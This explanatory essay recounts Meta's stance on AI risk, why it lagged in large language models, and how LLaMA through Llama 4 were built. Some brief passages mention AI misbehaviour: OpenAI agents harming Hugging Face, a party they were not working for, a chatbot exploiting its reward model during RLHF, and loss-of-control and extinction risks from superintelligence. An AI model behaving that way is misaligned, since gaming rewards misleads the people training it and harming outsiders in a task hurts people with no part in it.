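Zuckerberg has said much less about AI doom than LeCun, and his arguments are more about business and politics than about how AI works. In July 2017 he said during a Facebook broadcast from his garden that people who talk up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, so more people would die if it were slowed down. Musk, who had told American state governors a week or so earlier that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, replied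 on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "pretty limited". Zuckerberg was right that delay does harm, but his examples didn't answer Musk's warning, because a car can brake for pedestrians without general intelligence and Musk was not objecting to safer cars.

Zuckerberg took the danger more seriously in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He distinguished intentional from unintentional harm, and put the catastrophic science fiction scenarios in the second group. He argued that open models should be safer against unintentional harm because many outsiders could examine them. He expected governments and large companies to counter deliberate misuse because they would have more computing power than criminals, much as LeCun expected the good people to have better AI. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from China, since spies could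 steal the weights.

Open weights help outsiders study a model, but people can't simply read its goals from its parameters, and Meta can't correct every copy if somebody finds a problem later. Zuckerberg's argument about spies is a good objection to relying on secrecy, but it is equally a reason for companies to secure their models better.

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, and from then on he no longer treated the danger as something that only irresponsible people talked about. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He also said that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. In a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, he still argued for sharing superintelligence with as many people and businesses as possible, according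 to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026).

The dispute then moved from whether the danger was real to who should act on it. By September 2026 Amodei and Altman were discussing a slower pace of development. Zuckerberg refused to join calls for a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In his post of 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs already had enough reason to be careful, because people would not want agents that ignored their instructions and a lab whose models caused harm would face large legal claims. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

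Competition does punish some kinds of misalignment, because customers quickly notice an agent that doesn't do its job. But customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't the one giving them instructions. Liability fills some of that gap, as long as a court can identify the cause and the company can afford the damages. It can't deter a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay, or one that left no courts to award them. Zuckerberg's example of the Muse delay shows that a lab can choose to wait, but not that it would do so if it expected to lose the lead, which is the problem that coordination is meant to solve.

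### Was this the company's view?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Mobile World Live reported that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, highlighted the absence of any leaders from Meta among the signatories. LeCun had recently tweeted that AI researchers' most common reaction to such prophecies of doom was to facepalm.

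Meta's leaders were united in public, but that is weak evidence of what its thousands of other employees thought. Open dissent within Meta was rare before 2025. Perhaps few people disagreed, and perhaps those who did had little to gain by contradicting both their chief executive and a Turing Award winner. LeCun and Zuckerberg had different reasons for their views. LeCun expected engineers to avoid catastrophe by designing better systems than language models. Zuckerberg was spending billions on language models, and relied instead on openness, competition and the law. LeCun said Zuckerberg supported his research on world models, but the people Meta hired for its superintelligence project were entirely focused on language models, according to Storyboard18.

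The clearest dissenter is Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in June 2025 to run that project. Three months earlier, Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The paper treats superintelligence as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons and includes loss of control among its risks. Wang's warning in November 2026 that superintelligence could leave humanity disempowered or extinct was in line with his earlier views. Zuckerberg had put a man who took extinction seriously in charge of Meta's AI, and LeCun reported to Wang during his own last months at the company.

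## Why did Meta trail in large language models from 2019 to early 2023?

Zuckerberg hired Wang in 2025 because Meta had fallen behind in language models, as it had before. In July 2019 FAIR's RoBERTa matched the best language models on the standard reading tests. Ten months later OpenAI published GPT-3, and Meta took almost two years to release a model of the same size.

### How far behind was it?

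| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | About 10 billion, repeated an undisclosed number of times | Small versions first, all weights by November 2019 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 355 million | About 2 trillion, mostly repeats | Open weights |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | Paid use through OpenAI's servers |
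| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | 300 billion planned, from 180 billion of distinct text | Weights for approved researchers |
| November 2022 | Galactica | Meta | 120 billion | 450 billion, from 106 billion of distinct text | Open weights, and a public demo for three days |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Free website |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 65 billion (largest version) | 1.4 trillion | Weights for approved researchers |

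GPT-3 had almost 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa but took only about 70 times as many arithmetic operations to train, because RoBERTa went through its text about fifty times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which gives about 4.5 × 10²¹ for RoBERTa and 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B on 3 May 2022, just over 23 months later. Meta's researchers designed OPT to match GPT-3, so the gap is a good measure of Meta's lag. Training accounts for little of it. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, dates the main run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, so more than 17 of the 23 months had passed before it began. Preparation probably took only a few of those months.

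Other developers had built larger models by then. Google had announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, a month before OPT came out. DeepMind published its 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021 but had trained it a year earlier, within about seven months of GPT-3.

### OPT-175B

Outsiders could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service but could not examine its parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) introduced Open Pre-trained Transformers to give researchers a similar model to study. The team mostly copied GPT-3's published design. Susan Zhang, the first author, had previously worked at OpenAI on scaling up reinforcement learning (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*).

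The training text came from RoBERTa's datasets, a public collection called the Pile, and Reddit. The team kept only the longest chain of replies in each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit text by about two thirds. The team also left out parts of the Pile that had made small test runs unstable.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs, using the FSDP method to spread it across them. Hardware failed so often that in two months the team replaced more than 100 machines and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. It estimated that the run had also restarted automatically at least 70 times. Each time, training resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

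Sometimes the loss shot up instead of falling, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The team also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and it switched back. Lockwood estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

Meta also published the team's 114-page logbook, which shows how little computing power and time the team had. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based on the logbook, explains that the team had 1,024 GPUs for three months. A bug in the code for splitting the model across chips wasted some early test runs. The team abandoned its first full-scale attempt, run 11, when the measurements looked bad, and started again with run 12. It had too little time to search for the best settings, so it stayed close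 to those other developers had published.

The logbook put the cost of leaving the machines idle at $2,500 an hour. At that rate, three months would cost about $5.4 million. Salaries and earlier experiments would add to this, but the sum was small for a company of Meta's size.

OPT came close to GPT-3. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 16 language tests without worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, both models' scores varied unpredictably with size. With a few worked examples, OPT was somewhat behind on average. These comparisons are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues mostly used the scores OpenAI had published, and on one test they couldn't reproduce GPT-3's score through OpenAI's service.

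But this was the 2020 version of GPT-3. When a user gave OPT an instruction, it tended to write a conversation beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out. OpenAI had solved much of this problem by January 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, which it made the default for its customers that month. OPT also produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

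Training later did lower carbon emissions. Zhang and colleagues put OPT's at 75 tons, against an estimated 500 for GPT-3, largely because Nvidia's chips had improved since 2020, though they thought OPT's total would double if they counted test runs and downtime. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that anyone could download the smaller versions. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the largest, under a non-commercial licence.

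### Galactica

Six months later Meta released Galactica, a model that was better than its reputation. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it mainly on 48 million scientific papers and other academic documents, about 106 billion tokens in all. They went through this text a little over four times. Earlier research had suggested that repeating data could do harm, but the model kept improving until the fifth pass.

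Galactica answered 20.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, which was more than four times its size. But Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, got 33.6%. When asked to write out well-known equations from their names, Galactica was right 68.2% of the time and the latest GPT-3 49.0%.

Meta put a public demo of its Galactica language model online in mid-November 2022. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense, including an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass and citations of papers that did not exist. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that Galactica also refused some prompts, among them "racism" and "AIDS". *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) notes that Meta switched off the demo after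 three days but left the model available. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later.

Ross Taylor, Galactica's first author, explained the launch a year later in comments that Willison (2023) reproduced. He said that the eight people who built the model, about a tenth of the usual number, were overstretched and "lost situational awareness". They had released a base model online, without post-training, and relied on disclaimers to warn people that it made things up. They also wanted to collect real scientific questions for later training.

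ChatGPT also made things up. It differed from Galactica mainly in its post-training, which taught it to answer questions helpfully and refuse some. OpenAI also presented it as a general chatbot rather than a source of scientific knowledge. So by late 2022 Meta could pretrain a large model competently but was well behind in making one the public could use.

### Did Meta lack the hardware?

Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023), based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people, attributes much of Meta's trouble to its slowness to buy GPUs. Until 2022, Meta ran most of its AI work on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers. It also designed its own chip for running trained models (inference). By 2021 this combination was proving slower and less efficient than GPUs, so Meta cancelled a large rollout of its chip planned for 2022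 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead.

The new GPU clusters needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, so Meta paused or cancelled data centres in four places to redesign them. In September 2022 Santosh Janardhan, the new head of infrastructure, wrote that Meta had "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes" for AI. Google had been using its own AI chips since 2015.

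This is good evidence that Meta was unprepared to offer a chatbot to billions of people. It explains much less well why FAIR did not train something like GPT-3 in 2020, because the CPUs mostly served the main business. SemiAnalysis' *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice*, which harshly criticises the company's hardware decisions, also describes the CPU problem as one with recommendation models, the software that chooses what people see.

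Facebook could probably have trained a model of GPT-3's size in 2020 by using a quarter of its researchers' GPU cluster for a few months. In January 2022 Meta said that this cluster, designed in 2017, had 22,000 of Nvidia's V100s. OPT was trained on 992 A100s, each of which does the work of roughly two and a half to six V100s, so it used the equivalent of about 2,500 to 6,000 V100s. V100s have less memory than A100s, and connecting thousands of them for a single job would have been hard, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them.

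Meta trained OPT on another company's computers. Lockwood concludes from the names of tools in the training logbooks that the chips were in Microsoft's Azure cloud. If so, Meta's own data centres were not ready for the job, but a company with enough money could rent computers elsewhere.

### Was the computing power spread too thinly?

The 22,000-GPU cluster ran 35,000 training jobs a day, an average of at most about 15 GPU-hours per job. OPT-175B needed roughly 800,000 GPU-hours on faster chips, excluding interruptions. Facebook had the computing power for a very large model but was using it for thousands of small experiments.

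Meta also divided its language model work among separate teams. Three teams produced OPT, Galactica and LLaMA within ten months, though Galactica used the OPT team's training software. Zhang told the MLSys seminar that limited computing time had kept her team from properly testing its design choices, which made the experiments look "rather haphazard". Taylor's team of eight had no one to spare for checking the demo. One larger group might have trained a better model than any of the three. But Google also had several groups building large models, and DeepMind had its own, so division alone doesn't explain why Meta started so late.

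The lab's academic habits could explain part of the division. Researchers who are judged by their papers have reason to run their own experiments and be first authors, and little reason to spend months as one of many people maintaining a single training run. FAIR's record is consistent with this. Even after RoBERTa showed the value of more compute, the lab worked on new methods such as BART and RAG before attempting a much bigger model.

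But this evidence is indirect, and an emphasis on publishing did not stop other labs from scaling. DeepMind also valued publication, and it trained Gopher in 2020. The GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, won a best paper award at NeurIPS, so a lab that rewarded papers had good reason to want one like it.

### Did LeCun hold the lab back?

LeCun doubted language models early enough to influence Meta's work on them. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he wrote on Facebook that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. He had a large say in FAIR's research direction at the time. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, writes that the lab never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence and that LeCun avoided even the term AGI.

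LeCun did not stop the lab from working on language models. By the end of 2021 FAIR had trained ordinary language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and models with up to 1.1 trillion that used only some of their parameters for each token. OPT, Galactica and LLaMA followed while he was still chief AI scientist, and he defended Galactica in public.

LeCun's doubts more likely mattered because they gave him no reason to ask for the chips to train a large model. A lab that wants to devote a large share of its computing power to one model needs someone senior to argue for it against everyone else who wants the chips. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, then its head of research, believed in scaling and led the work on GPT-3. LeCun, FAIR's most prominent scientist, thought scaling was the wrong approach. Nobody can show that he would have got the chips if he had asked.

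### Bad press and departures

LeCun has given another reason for Meta's caution. When Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers, he said this was because of the reaction "last time we made an LLM available to everyone" (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*), a reference to Galactica.

The backlash against Galactica explains LLaMA's restricted release better than it explains the lag, most of which came before Galactica. It only partly explains the release, because Meta had put much the same restrictions on OPT-175B six months before the Galactica demo. Bad press may have persuaded Meta to return to that earlier policy, but it did not slow the research much, as LLaMA came out about three months after Galactica.

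Departures came too late to be a main cause. Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, reports that 11 of the 14 people credited on the LLaMA paper had left Meta, but that count is from May 2025. Reuters found that more than a dozen executives, nearly all of the leadership of AI infrastructure, left during the reorganisation of 2022. Their departures may have slowed Meta's attempt to fix the problem, but by then the company had already gone two years without its own equivalent of GPT-3.

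### A company with no use for a chatbot

Facebook had little reason to build a model like GPT-3, because its advertising business needed AI to predict what people would click on or watch. Before ChatGPT, the company had no big plans for a chatbot, according to Goldman's 2024 article. Four of Reuters' sources said it did not prioritize generative products until after ChatGPT's release. A Meta spokesperson disputed this, saying that several teams had been building such products for more than a year. But in February 2023 Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels".

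Zuckerberg was also focused on other things. According to a news feature that OODA Loop reposted, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, congratulated him at a conference in the summer of 2021 on a breakthrough by Facebook's AI team, and Zuckerberg had little idea what Pichai meant. Zuckerberg had not been closely involved with the lab since he started it. That autumn he renamed the company after the metaverse, the virtual world he expected to be its future.

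Lack of demand within Meta best explains the timing. In the 17 months before it began training OPT, the company had enough chips and people to build such a model, but Mark Zuckerberg wasn't asking for one and Meta's products didn't need one. Once ChatGPT showed that people wanted a chatbot, Zuckerberg set up Al-Dahle's product group within three months.

OpenAI had no such product in 2020 either, but it trained GPT-3 and then began selling access to it. Google built large language models even though a chatbot might threaten its search business, but it was slow to release them. The lack of a product explains why Facebook did not invest, but companies without one could still invest if their leaders believed that larger models would become much more capable. OpenAI's leaders believed this, partly because they were trying to build AGI.

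### The chips Zuckerberg ordered for Reels

Meta bought a great deal of computing power before it had any plan for a chatbot. In the April 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg how he had known to order H100s, Nvidia's new GPUs, in 2022, when investors were complaining about his spending. Zuckerberg said he ordered them because of Reels, the short-video feed on Facebook and Instagram that competes with TikTok.

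Facebook had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user already followed, which meant choosing among thousands. Reels recommended videos from strangers, so it had to choose among hundreds of millions. That required larger models and more GPUs, and a shortage of GPUs was slowing Meta's attempt to catch up with TikTok. Zuckerberg ordered enough for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order so that Meta would not be caught short again if something else came along. He expected any new use to involve training large models, but thought it would probably have to do with content.

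Zuckerberg's account is believable, partly because it gives him little credit for foresight. He told Patel that the decision "came from being behind". Reuters had reported the Nvidia order a year earlier, and Li's remark about ads, feeds and Reels confirms how Meta was using the chips in early 2023.

The order mattered more for later models than for the first LLaMA, which Meta trained on 2,048 of the older A100s. By April 2024 Meta had built two clusters of more than 20,000 GPUs each to train its largest models, and it expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Part of the computing power behind Llama therefore came from GPUs that Meta bought to compete in short videos, which Zuckerberg would have needed even if nobody had been trying to build AGI. But until ChatGPT came out, Meta used almost none of that computing power for language models.

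## How was Llama built, and what did it take from other labs?

The small FAIR team behind the first LLaMA started work before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) estimated in *LLaMA* that developing the models took 2,048 GPUs about five months. Meta released the models on 24 February 2023, so the team must have begun by about September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore doesn't explain why Meta built LLaMA, though it explains much of what Meta did next.

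### The Paris team and its American rival

Most of the LLaMA team worked in FAIR's Paris lab, while the researchers behind OPT-175B worked mainly in the United States. The Paris group thought a smaller, more efficient model could match much larger ones, and felt the OPT team was getting too much of the computing power. According to Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, the argument went up the chain of command but was not settled. Antoine Bordes, who ran the Paris lab, resigned a week before LLaMA came out, burnt out from working Californian hours. Meta then dropped OPT and moved people from both teams to Llama 2. By September 2023 more than half of LLaMA's 14 authors had left the company, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama*.

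The Paris team was short of computing power only in relative terms. It had 2,048 GPUs for five months, or about 7.5 million GPU-hours, more than three times what the OPT team had for OPT-175B a year earlier. The final runs for the four LLaMA models took about 1.8 million of those hours, and the rest presumably went on experiments and failed attempts. Touvron and colleagues thanked Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller of the OPT team for their help in removing duplicate text.

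The researchers called their model Genesis and wanted to release it openly. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams resisted, while executives argued about how to balance caution against speed after ChatGPT's release. The company settled on giving the weights to approved researchers.

### How much text does a model need?

LLaMA's main design choice was to train fairly small models on a lot of text. This choice came from research at OpenAI and DeepMind on how to allocate a fixed amount of compute.

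OpenAI's part came first. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss of each. With enough text and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss ∝ 1 / N^0.076

Doubling N cuts the loss by only about 5%, but the curve showed no sign of bending, so OpenAI had good reason to expect further gains from a much larger model. It published GPT-3 four months later. Kaplan and McCandlish led the scaling research and Dario Amodei guided it. All three later helped to found Anthropic.

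With D standing for the tokens of text, the usual six operations per parameter per token give a total compute C of roughly:

C = 6 × N × D

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Other labs largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, though the largest had three times as many parameters as the smallest.

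Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the losses to a formula with three terms:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. GPT-3 and its imitators were very large but trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D in roughly equal proportions, so with ten times the compute they should train a model about three times as big on about three times as much text.

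DeepMind's researchers traced part of their disagreement with OpenAI's scaling laws to the learning rate, which developers normally lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used one fixed schedule for every model and also read off losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule planned for their length. Many of the OpenAI models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

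DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also scored higher on most of the other tests, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only one pair of large models.

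The usual summary of the result is 20 tokens per parameter. If D is 20N, then C is 120N², so the best model size for a given amount of compute is the square root of C/120. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives that model's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. By DeepMind's rule, OpenAI should have used that compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

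| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 0.8 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
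| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 380 × 10²³ |

The correction came too late for OPT-175B, which had finished training in January 2022 on GPT-3's proportions. LLaMA-65B has almost exactly Chinchilla's.

Meta deliberately trained the smaller LLaMA models on well over the 20 tokens per parameter in DeepMind's rule. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Under the rule, Meta should have used LLaMA-13B's training compute on a model of about 25 billion parameters with half as much text, which would have been a little better but needed about twice as much compute to run. Touvron and colleagues preferred the smaller model, and found that their 7-billion-parameter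 model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

### What LLaMA could do

LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the training compute, and it could run on a single GPU. The smaller model scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which OpenAI had published GPT-3 scores. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 79.2 to 78.9 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage. The largest was 78.1 to 60.5 on a set of yes-or-no questions. On MMLU, it scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

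The GPT-3 used for comparison dated from 2020, and by 2023 OpenAI had much better models. LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% on MMLU, and 68.9% after Touvron and colleagues briefly trained it to follow instructions, while OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 77.4%. Chinchilla and Google's PaLM also beat the base LLaMA-65B on this test. Touvron and colleagues thought this might be because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the other models were trained on up to 2 terabytes of books.

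The researchers trained Llama only on text that anyone could download, so that Meta could release the results. About two thirds of it came from Common Crawl through FAIR's own CCNet program, and 15% came from C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. Some of this publicly available text was under copyright, and authors later sued Meta over its use of their books.

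The network was a standard transformer with three improvements, which Touvron and colleagues credited to other models. It normalised the inputs to each layer, as in GPT-3, used the SwiGLU activation function, as in PaLM, and marked word order with rotary embeddings, as in GPT-NeoX, an open model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. LLaMA's strength came mostly from combining known methods well and training on enough text.

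### Llama 2 and human feedback

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA. The paper lists its authors under "GenAI, Meta", Al-Dahle's product group, though several came from research. They include six of LLaMA's 14 authors, among them Hugo Touvron, and Ross Taylor, who had worked on Galactica.

Pretraining changed little apart from having 40% more text. Most of the new work was in post-training, where Meta had been weakest. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how they used RLHF to turn the pretrained model into a chatbot:

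1. They started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Contractors' examples worked better than millions from public collections, and 27,540 were enough.
2. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded which they preferred and by how much. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.
3. The team trained reward models, which read an answer and give it a score, to predict the annotators' choices. It built one for helpfulness and another for safety.
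4. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team trained the chatbot on that answer. This is called rejection sampling.
5. In the last round the team added proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly towards answers that score well.

The third step depends on a simple formula. If the reward model scores the preferred answer r₁ and the other answer r₂, its loss is:

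−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, and 1.31 if it swaps those scores, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. Meta also required a larger gap where annotators had a strong preference.

In the fifth step the chatbot could learn to exploit the reward model by writing odd text that scores well but that people dislike. The team therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the chatbot's behaviour moved away from its starting point:

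final reward = score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices in only 63.2% of the comparisons in Meta's own helpfulness test, where guessing would give 50%, though it reached 80.7% on pairs where annotators strongly preferred one answer. The team repeated the cycle five times with new comparisons, because a reward model becomes unreliable once the chatbot starts writing answers unlike those the model has scored before.

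Very little of this method began at Meta. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg of DeepMind were part of a group that trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Nisan Stiennon then led OpenAI's work applying the method to summarising text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) lists Amodei and Christiano among Stiennon's co-authors, and *Llama 2* cites the summarising work as the scheme its PPO stage followed. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the next applications, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, a version of Gopher. Meta took its ranking formula from InstructGPT.

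Meta also used about 356,000 comparisons published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Touvron and colleagues began training their reward models on this data while their own annotators were still working, and they kept using it afterwards. The safety model's training data included all of Anthropic's comparisons about harmlessness. Anthropic's research also inspired a technique for making the chatbot remember an instruction throughout a conversation.

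Llama 2 came close to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in human ratings. On about 4,000 prompts, raters preferred Llama 2 on 36% and ChatGPT on 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties. But the prompts included no coding or reasoning problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, the pretrained Llama 2 solved 29.9% of problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, which had come out four months before Llama 2.

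LeCun's main contribution was to push for an open release of Llama 2. In a talk reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he recalled that Meta's leaders debated the release every week and that he and Bosworth argued vehemently for it. Pineau was also in favour, according to Fortune (2024). Zuckerberg eventually agreed and asked them how to do it.

### General intelligence as a goal

On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and release it openly, and that he was bringing FAIR closer to Al-Dahle's product group. He told The Verge that Meta's future products would need general intelligence and that the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems, reasons unrelated to the dangers of AGI.

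He gave Patel a more specific account that April. Meta had not prioritised coding for Llama 2 because it did not expect people to ask for code on WhatsApp, he said. It then found that training on code improved a model's general reasoning, which even an ordinary assistant needed. Llama 2's score on HumanEval fits this account, as does the training text Meta chose for Llama 3, which was 17% code and 25% mathematics and reasoning. Code from GitHub had made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training text.

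Meta released two Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in July. To choose the size of the largest model, its researchers built their own scaling laws with the methods of Kaplan and Hoffmann. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they trained models of up to 16 billion parameters on at most 10²² FLOP, then extrapolated to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 4,000 times larger. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, about twice as many tokens per parameter as under DeepMind's rule. They also estimated that small departures from the best size would hardly matter at this scale.

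Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 H100s. At the speed its researchers reported, the run would take about 67 days without a break, but faulty GPUs and memory errors alone interrupted training 220 times. Meta had trained LLaMA on its research cluster, but it moved the Llama 3 runs to the clusters that served its products, which it had designed to be more reliable.

The researchers avoided anything that might make training unstable. They kept the standard transformer and replaced PPO with direct preference optimization, a method from Stanford that trains the chatbot on people's choices between answers, without a reward model scoring each new one. They took 100,000 of the model's 128,000 tokens from tiktoken, OpenAI's published tool for splitting text. Each token covered 3.94 characters of English on average, up from 3.17, so the same compute could process about a quarter more text.

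This cautious approach worked. In Meta's tests, Llama 3.1 405B beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 of 16 benchmarks. It was ahead of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two months before, on nine and behind on seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better on hard science questions, scoring 59.4% to Llama's 51.1%. Meta chose the tests, but few outsiders disputed that it now had a model near the frontier. Llama 3.1 came out 16 months after the first GPT-4, a shorter gap than the 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B.

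### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and said it was still training a much larger one called Behemoth. The Llama 4 models used a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model's parameters among experts. Meta had rejected this design for Llama 3 because it wanted to keep training stable, and DeepSeek had since used it successfully.

Maverick entered near the top of LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation and released a different one to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on the test questions.

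LeCun later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This supports the complaint about LMArena but not the rumour about test questions. However, LeCun was describing other people's work and was leaving the company.

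Leaderboard aside, the Llama 4 models disappointed people, and Fortune reported that they lagged behind those from OpenAI and Google. LeCun blamed a product group that he said ignored FAIR's new ideas and chose what was safe and proven. But the group had been just as conservative with Llama 3, which succeeded. By 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek had released reasoning models, and Llama 4 did not include one, so copying the previous year's methods no longer produced a model close to the best. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. Zuckerberg hired Wang two months after the release.

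### What Meta supplied and what it borrowed

| Part of Llama | From Meta | From OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An early form of gated units | Normalisation as in GPT-3 | Transformer and SwiGLU (Google), rotary embeddings (researchers in China) |
| Size of model and amount of text | Extra training for cheap use, its own laws for Llama 3 | Scaling laws (OpenAI), Chinchilla correction (DeepMind) | Earlier power laws (Baidu) |
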